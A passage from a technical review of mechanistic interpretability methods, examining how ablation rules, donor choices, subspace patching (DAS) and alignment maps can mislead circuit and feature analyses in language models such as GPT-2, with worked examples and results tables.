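$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the replacement rule (random donors, means or zeros), $p_M$ is the intact network's output distribution, and $p_{S,a}$ is the circuit's. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are, so a perfect circuit scores 0 and all others score below 0.

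The second score, $Q$, measures behaviour on held-out prompts. On most tasks, it is the share of answers on 100 new prompts that match the intact network's answers, even when those are wrong. On Greater-Than, it is the share of answers that give a later year. $Q$ uses three random donors per prompt, whichever rule $F$ uses.

In any pair, let $B$ be the circuit with the better held-out behaviour and $W$ the one with the worse. Faithfulness *misranks* the pair when

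$$Q(B) > Q(W)\quad\text{but}\quad F_a(W) > F_a(B)$$

A researcher who trusts $F$ will then keep $W$, although a better circuit of the same size was available.

To study the score without a search algorithm, Geng and colleagues made the candidates by editing the known circuits. They removed between one connection and 75% of the connections, and added the same number from outside the circuit. They made 180 variants each for IOI and Greater-Than, and compared them with the original circuit and with one another. The acronym circuit consists of whole attention heads, so they swapped heads instead of connections. They also calculated faithfulness a second way, using the logit difference between correct and incorrect answers.

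| Pairs compared | Faithfulness score | Misranked under resampling | Under means | Under zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, two edited circuits | KL divergence | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Greater-Than, two edited circuits | Logit difference | 9.2% | 11.1% | 24.6% |
| IOI, original and edited circuit | KL divergence | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| IOI, original and edited circuit | Logit difference | 2.2% | 5.0% | 78.9% |

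On Greater-Than, zero ablation with the KL score misranks more pairs of circuits than a coin toss, which would misrank at most half. In the misranked pairs, the higher-ranked circuit's held-out result is on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's, compared with 1.2 points under resampling.

The IOI rows show why no single rule is the safest. With the KL score, replacing values with means misranks a third of the pairs, while using zeros misranks hardly any. With the logit difference, means work well but zeros misrank nearly four-fifths. Both scores come from the same circuits and runs, and differ only in how the researcher summarises the output. Even with the KL score, zeros work well only in comparisons with the original circuit. When Geng and colleagues compared two edited IOI circuits, zeros misranked 19.5% of pairs.

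Misranking also rises and then falls as the edit gets larger. With mean replacement and the KL score, the original IOI circuit scored worse than 2 of the 30 circuits with one changed connection, 25 of the 30 with 5% changed, and none of those with half changed. The circuits with 5% changed still agree with the intact network on about 95% of held-out answers, compared with 99% for the original. The score can be used to identify a badly damaged circuit, but it often ranks the slightly damaged circuits that a search is likely to return above the original.

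### Circuits from automated searches

Edited circuits might not resemble those researchers find in practice, so Geng and colleagues also ran four search methods, 30 times each per task. ACDC removes connections one at a time and checks the effect. EAP estimates every connection's effect at once from gradients, and EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several intermediate points. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep by gradient descent. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks, using the KL score and comparing only circuits found by the same method.

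| Search method | Resampling | Means | Zeros | Average loss in $Q$ when misranked under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Resampling misranks between 13.2% and 24.4% of these pairs, far more than it did for the edited circuits, but the last column makes this less alarming. On IOI, $Q$ is computed from 100 prompts with three donors each, so a loss of one point is three answers out of 300. Search methods tend to return circuits of similar quality, so some of these reversals are probably sampling noise. In the edited pool, by contrast, about two-thirds of zero ablation's misrankings on the four language-model tasks lose at least 5 points, compared with about an eighth under resampling.

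Resampling has the lowest rate for every method in the table, but the comparison favours it because held-out behaviour is also scored under resampling. A circuit that performs well with random donors therefore scores better on both $F$ and $Q$. If $Q$ used zeros, zero ablation would probably look much better. Geng and colleagues needed some fixed standard, and they support theirs by noting that the known circuits in InterpBench agree with the intact networks on at least 97% of held-out answers. However, the published circuit for Python documentation agrees on only 34%, and circuits found by three of the four search methods do better on average.

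Any test of a circuit has to assign some value to the connections the circuit leaves out, so there may be no neutral alternative. Geng and colleagues therefore claim only that faithfulness does not track behaviour, not that the circuit with the higher $Q$ is the real mechanism.

### Restoring the intact network's signals

Geng and colleagues blame the misrankings on *context distortion*. The components inside a circuit compute as usual, but the researcher has replaced some of their inputs. The same replacements can disrupt one circuit less than another, and the less disrupted circuit may score higher as a result.

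To test this, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs from the automated searches and restored the original signals on some connections, giving both circuits the values that the intact network produces there for the same prompt. They changed nothing else, including which circuit counted as better. They grouped connections by the component that receives them and tried up to ten random selections of groups at each of five sizes. A reversal counted as undone only if the better circuit ranked higher on faithfulness with the same selection on both the validation prompts and the held-out ones.

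They undid 96 of the 100 reversals. In 60 cases, the smallest selection was enough, and it typically covered the replaced inputs to a single component.

Each of the 100 pairs had to differ by at least half a point in $Q$ and be misranked on both sets of prompts. This selection removes most of the noise, but it also means that the 96% figure doesn't apply to misrankings in general. The search was also permissive, allowing up to 50 attempts per pair and, at the largest size, restoring 80% of the groups. It would help to know how often the same search could overturn a *correct* ranking. If it could do so nearly as often, the result would mainly show that rankings of similar circuits are fragile. Restored signals can also carry information that the circuit would never compute, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

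Half of the selected pairs had been misranked under resampling, and restoring signals fixed 49 of those 50. These pairs are the hardest to interpret because $F$ and $Q$ already used the same replacement rule for them, so altered inputs can't be the whole reason the two scores disagreed. Part of the reason must be that $F$ compares entire probability distributions, while $Q$ uses only the answers. These cases do show that donor values can determine which circuit looks better, even though every donor value comes from a real prompt. Such values can still be unnatural in the conditional sense.

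### A conclusion that holds under zeros and means

Some findings don't depend on the replacement rule. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured whether circuits are consistent from one prompt to the next and specific to one task, using six tasks and five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of attention heads and feed-forward blocks with the highest importance scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the prompts.

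These circuits were consistent across prompts. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's selection belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Zeroing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. Single neurons were less consistent but more specific. Only 3.9% of a prompt's selected neurons belonged to the task's set, but zeroing a task's own neurons hurt its performance far more than zeroing another task's.

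Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and report that the conclusions still hold. This supports the accuracy drops, which are the only results that the ablation value affects. It does not test consistency, which comes from importance scores that estimate the effect of patching in activations from a matched prompt. The choice of scoring method mattered a great deal. Circuits found for the same task by EAP-IG and a second method had an overlap of 0.23 (1 means identical), lower than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

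The conclusion that many tasks rely on largely the same feed-forward blocks is also coarse, so only a large distortion would hide it. Choosing between two circuits that differ in a few dozen connections requires a much more precise measurement, and the replacement rule can easily determine which circuit is chosen.

### Three donor rules for autoencoder features

Rankings of features are just as sensitive. Since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, many researchers describe activations with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network trained to rebuild an activation $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of learned directions:

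$$\hat x = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_j$ is a direction of length 1, and each coefficient $z_j$ is zero or positive. In the version discussed here, at most 64 coefficients can be positive for any token. A direction together with its coefficient is a *feature*, and ideally each feature corresponds to something meaningful in the text. For GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the dictionary has 3,072 directions.

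Researchers usually rank features by importance by setting each feature's coefficient to zero in turn, letting the model continue from the rebuilt activation, and recording how much its next-token loss rises. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same autoencoder from several random starting points to check whether the top-ranked features reflect the model or only one training run of the autoencoder. A feature counts as *shared* with another run if that run contains a direction whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. The sharing rate is the percentage of features in a chosen group that are shared, averaged over comparisons between one run and the others.

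In GPT-2, 46.6% of all features were shared. Among the 50 that seemed most important, the rate was 5.5%, so nearly all of them disappeared when the autoencoder was retrained.

An obvious suspicion is that the zeros are to blame. Delisle and Tan therefore repeated the ranking with replacement coefficients that the same feature takes on other text, using three rules:

- *Any value.* At every token, the new coefficient comes from all the values the feature takes, including its many zeros.
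- *Zeros kept.* Where the feature is inactive, it stays inactive. Where it is active, another of its positive values replaces the current one.
- *Zeros kept, position matched.* As above, but the new value comes from tokens at a similar position in their text.

Under these three rules, the sharing rate of GPT-2's top 50 features was 4.0%, 83.0% and 87.0%. All three rules are natural in the marginal sense, because every replacement is a value the feature has actually taken, yet they produce very different lists.

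| Model | Any value | Zeros kept | Zeros kept, position matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 6.0% | 50.5% | 75.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |

For the last four models, Delisle and Tan tested only part of the dictionary. The jump is much smaller in some models than in GPT-2, and absent in Gemma-2-9B.

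### Why the jump is so large

Many language models produce extremely large values, called *massive activations*, at a few token positions. Because of them, 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle-layer activations lies along a single direction. An autoencoder has to reproduce this direction almost perfectly to get a low error. It can do so with one feature that points along the direction, or with several that point partly along it and partly sideways, if their sideways parts cancel. Both solutions give the same error, and the training objective limits only the number of active features, so each run ends up with its own combination.

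To see how this affects importance, suppose the activation has size 100 along the dominant direction and 0 perpendicular to it. Two features, one 60 degrees to either side of the dominant direction, can rebuild this activation if both have coefficient 100. They contribute (50, 86.6) and (50, −86.6), which add up to (100, 0).

| What happens to the first feature | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, at 100 | (100, 0) |
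| Set to zero | (50, −86.6) |
| Replaced with a similar positive value, 98 | (99, −1.7) |

When two features have sideways parts that cancel, setting one feature to zero leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. This creates a large error in a direction where the original activation had no component. Delisle and Tan found that this error causes the damage in GPT-2. Removing only the sideways parts of the top 50 features, one feature at a time, reproduced 97.5% of the total effect of removing the features completely.

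Their analysis concerns zero ablation, but it suggests why the donor rules differ so much. Under "any value", the replacement is usually zero, because these features are inactive on most tokens, so the cancellation breaks just as it does under zero ablation. Occasionally the opposite happens, and an ordinary token receives a huge coefficient that belongs to a massive activation. When zeros are kept, neither can happen. If massive activations are nearly the same size from text to text, the new coefficient is close to the old one and the sideways parts still almost cancel. The feature then has little effect and drops out of the top 50, and features that recur between runs take its place. Matching positions brings the values closer still, since massive activations depend heavily on position. (Replacing all the cancelling features from one shared donor token, in the way causal scrubbing shares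 donors, should also preserve the cancellation.)

If cancelling features cause the disagreement, removing the dominant direction should make the three rules agree. Delisle and Tan removed it by training autoencoders on activations without that direction and adding it back afterwards. GPT-2's sharing rates became 77.5%, 85.0% and 89.0%. In Pythia-1.4B, where even position matching had reached only 42.5%, they rose to 93.5%, 95.5% and 97.5%. The Gemma-2-9B results are also consistent with this explanation, because that model's dominant direction accounts for only 70% of the variance.

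Keeping the zeros avoids an artefact here, but it is a narrower test because it never switches an active feature off. A feature that signals something by being on or off, always with about the same strength, could therefore be vital to the model and still score near zero. A high sharing rate shows that the selected features don't depend on the random starting point, but it doesn't prove that they are important.

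A separate experiment gives some reason to distrust the original zero-ablation ranking. Delisle and Tan tried to make each model switch between "is" and "are" by patching five of the top 50 features. With the zero-ablation ranking, they never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction, the success rates rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, which are still low.

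### Putting the intervention distribution into the claim

If the replacement rule can change the result this much, a score means little without it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes to make the rule part of the claim. The quantity to be estimated, which statisticians call the *estimand*, is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal D\times\Pi}\big[Y(X,I)\big]$$

Here $X$ is an input drawn from a stated distribution $\mathcal D$, $I$ is an intervention drawn from a stated distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. $\Pi$ is the intervention distribution. For zero ablation of a fixed component, it contains a single intervention. For resampling, it includes the rule for drawing donors. If $Y$ measures disagreement between a network and its explanation, then fidelity is $F = 1-\theta$. (This $F$ runs from 0 to 1, unlike the score Geng and colleagues use.)

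Asiaee demonstrates the effect of $\Pi$ on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The explanations are smaller networks that keep only some of the 512 units in the original network's second hidden layer. Each trial is an interchange intervention on two images, which tests whether the original network and the smaller one still predict the same digit when both take some of the kept units' values from the second image. Each kept unit is swapped independently with probability $p$, so with 256 kept units, about 26 are swapped at $p = 0.1$ and about 128 at $p = 0.5$.

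| How the smaller network was made | Units kept | Fidelity at $p=0.5$ | Fidelity at $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging units with learned maps | 128 | 0.483 | 0.956 |
| Keeping the units that vary most | 128 | 0.493 | 0.917 |
| Merging units with learned maps | 256 | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Keeping the units that vary most | 256 | 0.689 | 0.990 |
| Keeping random units | 256 | 0.521 | 0.954 |

At $p = 0.1$, all of these explanations look good. At $p = 0.5$, none comes near 0.90, and some agree with the original network less than half the time. With 128 units, the two methods switch order, though their difference at $p = 0.5$ is well within the margin of error.

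The results at $p = 0.5$ could mean that the explanations are poor, or that the test is unreasonable. Swapping half of the units creates a mixture of two digits that a single image is unlikely to produce, and two networks that agree on every real image may well disagree on such a mixture. At $p = 0.1$, most of the activation still comes from one image.

Asiaee also measured how much the conclusion depends on how disagreement is scored. He compared three measures at four swap probabilities between 0.05 and 0.5: whether the predicted digits matched, a KL divergence, and a squared-distance-type measure ($L_2$), with the last two limited to a fixed range. Up to $p = 0.2$, all fidelity estimates were between 0.94 and 0.99, and the three measures were statistically indistinguishable. At $p = 0.5$, fidelity was 0.674 by matching digits and 0.578 by KL divergence, and the two confidence intervals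 no longer overlapped. A more disruptive intervention therefore lowers the score and makes it depend more on the choice of measure, much as the IOI rankings depended more on that choice under means and zeros.

### What a tight interval cannot show

The framework's main technical contribution is its confidence intervals. Researchers often watch results come in and stop when they look convincing, which makes an ordinary interval invalid. Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, which have a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the true value at every sample size simultaneously. Researchers can therefore check the results after every trial and stop at any point. A version that takes advantage of low variance needs far fewer trials than the simplest one. For the 256 units that vary most, at $p = 0.1$, it needed 64 trials instead of 1,141 to establish a fidelity of at least 0.90.

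A researcher can look for failures without changing the claim by drawing from a different distribution $q$ that favours interventions likely to cause disagreement. If each score is multiplied by $\Pi(I)/q(I)$, the average still estimates fidelity under the original $\Pi$. To prevent enormous weights, $q$ always includes a fixed share of draws from $\Pi$.

All of this reduces uncertainty about $\theta$, and $\theta$ depends on $\Pi$. With enough trials, the interval for the 256 most variable units narrows to about 0.99 if $p$ is 0.1, and to about 0.69 if $p$ is 0.5. Both intervals would be correct, but they wouldn't show which value of $p$ makes the better test, because the trials for each interval all use the same $p$. Similarly, if zero ablation truly ranks the worse Greater-Than circuit higher, testing it on more prompts will only make the researcher more confident in the wrong choice.

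Asiaee describes this as the difference between estimation, which his method addresses, and identification, which concerns whether the explanation captures the causal structure of interest. For example, he ran GPT-2 small on corrupted IOI prompts and restored the normal activations of a few attention heads. Restoring three heads recovered 96.4% of the correct behaviour and restoring thirteen recovered 97.2%, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Both estimates are precise, but such similar scores do little to show whether the other ten heads belong in the explanation, because that depends on what the corrupted prompts left intact.

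Asiaee advises reporting results for a small family of distributions, including weak and strong interventions. If a conclusion holds across the family, the choice of $\Pi$ matters less. If it changes, the researcher has to argue for one distribution on other grounds, such as how closely its interventions resemble states the network reaches on real inputs.

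## Subspace patches that work through a dormant pathway

Natural donors don't guarantee that resemblance when a researcher swaps only part of an activation, as the small True/False network showed. The swap can produce exactly the predicted output through a pathway that carries no signal on any real input.

### Patching along one direction

The simplest partial swap replaces an activation's coefficient along a single direction $v$ of length 1. Any activation $h$ is the sum of a part along $v$, which is $(v\cdot h)\,v$, and a remainder. The patch keeps the recipient's remainder and takes the part along $v$ from the donor:

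$$\hat h = h_{\text{rec}} + (v\cdot h_{\text{don}} - v\cdot h_{\text{rec}})\,v$$

This is distributed alignment search (DAS) with one selected coordinate. The patch can change the output only if the donor and recipient have different coefficients along $v$, and if moving the activation along $v$ affects later layers. A direction that the network really uses to carry a feature has both properties. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that $v$ can also get them from two unrelated directions:

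- A *disconnected* direction varies with the input, but changing it never affects the output.
- A *dormant* direction can affect the output, but hardly varies across real inputs.

Let $v = (u_{\text{disc}} + u_{\text{dorm}})/\sqrt2$, where the two directions are perpendicular, and let $\delta$ be the difference between donor and recipient along $u_{\text{disc}}$. Their coefficients along $v$ then differ by $\delta/\sqrt2$, and the patch adds

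$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\,v = \frac{\delta}{2}\,u_{\text{disc}} + \frac{\delta}{2}\,u_{\text{dorm}}$$

The first term has no effect on later layers. The second moves the activation along the dormant direction by an amount that depends on the donor, so a difference that the network never uses now controls the output. Patching along either direction alone would not change the output.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden values are $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. $h_1$ is disconnected, $h_2$ is dormant and $h_3$ carries the signal. Suppose the recipient is $x = 1$, the donor is $x = 5$, and $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$.

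| State | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Donor | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Recipient with the donor's $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Recipient patched along $v$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches give the donor's output, so the output can't show which direction the network uses. The coefficient along $v$ rises from 0.71 to 3.54, the donor's value, and the coefficients along the two directions perpendicular to $v$ are still the recipient's. Each of the three is therefore natural, but together they give $h_2 = 2$, and $h_2$ is 0 on every real input.

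The patch on $h_3$ also creates an unnatural state, because $h_1$ and $h_3$ are always equal on real inputs. This mismatch is harmless, since nothing later depends on $h_1$. An unnatural state is therefore a reason to check how the patch worked, but it doesn't prove that the result is misleading.

### Why optimisation finds these directions

A randomly chosen direction would rarely combine the two ingredients in useful amounts, but DAS searches for whichever direction produces the desired output.

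A short calculation shows how much room this leaves. Let $D$ be the donor's activation minus the recipient's, and suppose the output is linear, with weights $w$. Swapping the whole activation changes the output by $D\cdot w$, while patching along $v$ changes it by $(v\cdot D)(v\cdot w)$. The largest value that any direction of length 1 can reach is

$$\max_{v}\,(v\cdot D)(v\cdot w) = \tfrac12\big(\lVert D\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert + D\cdot w\big)$$

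If later layers don't respond to the difference between the two inputs, $D\cdot w$ is 0 and swapping the whole activation does nothing. Swapping only along the best single direction still changes the output by $\tfrac12\lVert D\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert$, half of what it would if $D$ and $w$ were aligned. In the copying network, a full swap raises the output by 4, and a swap along the best direction raises it by 8.3. A partial swap that has a larger effect than the full one is therefore a warning sign.

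### A feed-forward block that shouldn't matter

Makelov and colleagues returned to GPT-2 small and indirect object identification to look for the effect in a real model. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass information to the later name mover heads about whether the repeated name came first or second. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and earlier work had found that it contributes almost nothing to the task.

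This block expands each 768-dimensional vector into 3,072 hidden values, then multiplies them by an output matrix to return to 768 dimensions. The hidden activation therefore has at least 2,304 independent directions that are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the block's output.

The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the block's hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. In testing, the donor and recipient differed only in the order of the two names, as in "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text starting "Then, John and Mary". A successful patch makes the model choose the repeated name. The names, objects, places and sentence template in the test did not appear in training.

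Their main check was to remove the part of each direction that later weights map to zero and patch along the rest. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so there they kept only the part that affects the queries of three name mover heads.

| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Block: whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
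| Block: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Block: same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

At 100%, the two names are tied on average. Patching the block's direction removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, but swapping the whole block slightly strengthens that preference. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when the ignored part is removed, even though that part can't affect the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream passes both tests. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

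Other checks support this. The two name orders differ much more along the ignored part of the block's direction than along the rest, as the construction requires. DAS found an even stronger direction when the researchers used a block with random weights and added the patch's effect to the real block's output. That effect can't come from anything the block learned, and seems to depend on the block's position between components that exchange the information. Searching for 100 dimensions instead of one didn't help either, since the resulting patch removed 62% of the logit difference.

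Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, because everything that reaches the later layers at that token position must pass through it. They also advise checking which components write to the direction and which respond to it, instead of relying on the output alone.

### Changing facts through the same route

The second experiment used GPT-2 XL and pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, DAS found a direction in a feed-forward block that made the model give the donor's city. Removing the ignored part of the direction eliminated the effect, and swapping the whole hidden activation barely changed the logits.

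This result also bears on editing facts. Meng and colleagues' edit adds a matrix $ab^\top$ to a block's output weights, so for a hidden activation $h$ the block's output gains $(b\cdot h)\,a$. A patch along $v$ also adds a multiple of one fixed vector. Makelov and colleagues approximated each edit with a close relative of the patch, which has no donor and doesn't restrict $v$ to length 1. In layers 20 to 35 the two interventions were very similar. They scored the approximation as

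$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o') - p_{\text{before}}(o')}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o')}$$

where $p(o')$ is the probability of the new, false answer. Without the ignored part of $v$, every score was below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant route in a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers where tracing hadn't located them.

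Makelov and colleagues conclude that every feed-forward block between two communicating components probably contains a misleading direction of this kind. Their argument has two steps. First, a block's output matrix can produce any vector in the residual stream, including one that later components respond to, so some hidden direction can cause the desired effect. Second, if the residual stream separates inputs by a feature, the block's hidden activation usually will too, even within the dimensions that the output matrix ignores. They support both steps with experiments, but they demonstrate the full effect in only two tasks and don't estimate how often it occurs.

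### The reply from DAS's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept much of the evidence but reject the word "illusion". Natural activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason to expect none of this variation to lie in the dimensions that later weights zero out, so a direction that faithfully represents a feature will usually overlap those dimensions. They agree that patches like the one in the feed-forward block will be common, but call this "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". They don't estimate how often such patches mislead, because in their view the patches reveal real causal structure.

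They illustrate this by applying the main check to $h_3$ in the copying network. Removing the ignored part of $(0, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the direction that really carries the signal.

This counterexample depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patch formula requires, the output is again 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss entirely here, although according to a footnote in the reply it would make the loss larger. But the check still can't be used to rule out the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which also keeps its full effect after rescaling because only one direction affects this network's single output. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the 20% for $h_3$. The check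 can be more informative for GPT-2's block, where up to 768 dimensions matter, but a loss of effect isn't proof on its own.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Their run of DAS switched 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block, close to the original figures. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also argue that the percentage of logit difference removed can exaggerate an effect, because it reaches about 50% when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025.

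That is a fair warning about the metric, but GPT-2 typically favours the right name by 33 to 1 on this task. Removing 46.7% of the logit difference would still leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. Several heads signal name order, so a single component can matter without switching many answers by itself.

Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to match the algorithm "return the donor's answer", and many directions could do that. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Geiger, one of DAS's developers, co-wrote both that version and the reply. But overfitting doesn't explain the indirect-object result, because that direction worked on new names and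 a new template.

The two sides still disagree about what counts as part of the mechanism. The copying network's hidden values can be written in rotated coordinates where $v$ carries the input, one of the other two directions is disconnected, and the other is dormant. Makelov and colleagues concede that this makes the labels arbitrary in the toy example. They argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the feed-forward block with the residual stream, and that these components have different roles. Wu and colleagues argue that a network can implement the same variable in several ways at once, just as $x - x + x$ equals $x$, and that causal tests needn't single out one of them.

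A block could therefore contain two real signals that cancel, and swapping the whole block would miss both. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that signals would cancel almost exactly in block after block, and the random-weights result supports their view. The patch reveals a fact about the function GPT-2 computes, but it is poor evidence that the block encodes name order on ordinary text.

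Wu and colleagues also write that interchange interventions stay within the region of natural activations by construction, but the state (3, 2, 1) in the copying network is a counterexample.

### Parasite features

Patching in the residual stream does not fully prevent misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) got DAS to link unrelated features there, using directions that do not have to be disconnected or dormant.

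Sutter and colleagues start with a *discriminative* direction, along which activations separate according to some feature of the input, and a *steering* direction, along which moving the activation changes the output predictably. A *parasite feature* arises when the intervention uses the discriminative direction to push activations along the steering direction, although the network processes the two independently. The link between them is the spurious pathway. Sutter and colleagues don't formally define "independently", but they say it is sufficient that either the two directions concern unrelated features of the data or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the threshold at which the steering direction changes the output.

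For example, English verbs agree with their subject in number but not in gender, so a model should continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". One direction in its activations may still separate men from women, and another will control the choice between "is" and "are". Patching along a direction that combines the two makes gender appear to control the verb.

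To the usual DAS rotation, Sutter and colleagues add a small amount of stretching and skewing, which lets the intervention measure one direction, $r$, and write along another, $q$:

$$\hat h = h_{\text{rec}} + \big(r\cdot(h_{\text{don}} - h_{\text{rec}})\big)\,q,\qquad r\cdot q = 1$$

With a rotation, $r$ and $q$ are the same. If they can differ, $r$ can be the discriminative direction and $q$ can be $r$ plus a multiple $\lambda$ of the steering direction. $\lambda$ must be large enough to change the output when the feature differs, but small enough to leave the output unchanged when the feature is the same.

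Suppose the discriminative coordinate lies between 0.9 and 1 for women and between −1 and −0.9 for men. The steering coordinate naturally stays between −1 and 1, and the output changes only when it goes above 3 or below −3. With $\lambda = 3$, a swap between a man and a woman shifts the steering coordinate by at least 5.4, enough to cross a threshold from anywhere in its natural range. A swap between two women shifts it by at most 0.3. Any $\lambda$ between about 2.2 and 20 would work. An equal mix in a rotation corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$, which is too weak here, though Sutter and colleagues show that rotations can also produce parasites under stricter conditions.

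They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the activations are separated well enough in this sense. For full equivalence, the network must also give the algorithm's answers without any intervention, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing. This requirement rules out the gender example, since the model doesn't normally write "the woman are", though it still allows a plausible but false account of a task the model performs well.

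Two-digit addition may be such a case. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of these sums right, and a published benchmark includes the hypothesis that it uses a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying this variable's value from "18 and 11", which has no carry, into "27 and 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations alone had failed to find such a variable. Sutter and colleagues succeeded by applying a linear map to just two coordinates after the rotation and swapping one of them. The same kind of map made the subject's gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1B.

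To test whether such a feature is a parasite, they move test prompts to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates and record how the output changes. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, singular and plural prompts each lie in the region that produces the matching verb form. In the addition and gender experiments, the natural prompts form two groups along one diagonal, in a region where the output doesn't change. The output changes only when prompts move far enough along the other diagonal. Taking *both* coordinates from a donor should therefore have little effect, just as swapping the whole feed-forward block did in GPT-2.

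They also removed the two-dimensional plane from Llama's activations. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas it averaged 99.12% when they removed random planes. The plane is not essential for addition, though other components may have compensated for its loss.

In the most persuasive control, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to make the carry signal shift the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9, instead of 10. No sensible account of addition predicts these shifts, but every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. Success with a shift of 10 therefore adds almost no support for the carry hypothesis, because the method succeeds just as readily with false hypotheses. The control doesn't refute the carry hypothesis either, since Llama may represent the carry nonlinearly.

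Parasites can also be harder to detect than the pathway in GPT-2's feed-forward block. A steering direction may be active on some real inputs, so the patched activation can be one that the network produces on other inputs but not on this recipient. The activation would then be jointly natural but not conditionally natural, and comparing it with a broad sample of activations might not reveal the problem.

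### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

An *alignment map* is the function that converts an activation into the coordinates a researcher swaps. Rotations and linear maps may miss features that a network represents nonlinearly, so there is good reason to try more flexible maps. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), an earlier paper led by Sutter, found that sufficiently complex maps achieved near-perfect alignment in every network tested, including ones that couldn't perform the task. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained network. Sutter and colleagues say in the later paper that, with no limit on the map, any network can be matched to any algorithm.

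This can happen without any divergence. Imagine a network that takes two bits, $a$ and $b$, and outputs 1 if they differ. Suppose the activation at a middle layer is $(s, b)$, where $s$ is already the answer, and later layers output $s$. A researcher wrongly believes that this layer still stores $a$ and that later layers compare $a$ with $b$.

A nonlinear map can recover $a$ from $(s, b)$, because $a$ equals $b$ when $s$ is 0 and differs from $b$ when $s$ is 1. To test the hypothesis, the researcher converts the activation to $(a, b)$, replaces $a$ with the donor's value and converts back:

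| | Activation $(s, b)$ | After the map $(a, b)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Donor | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Recipient with the donor's $a$ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

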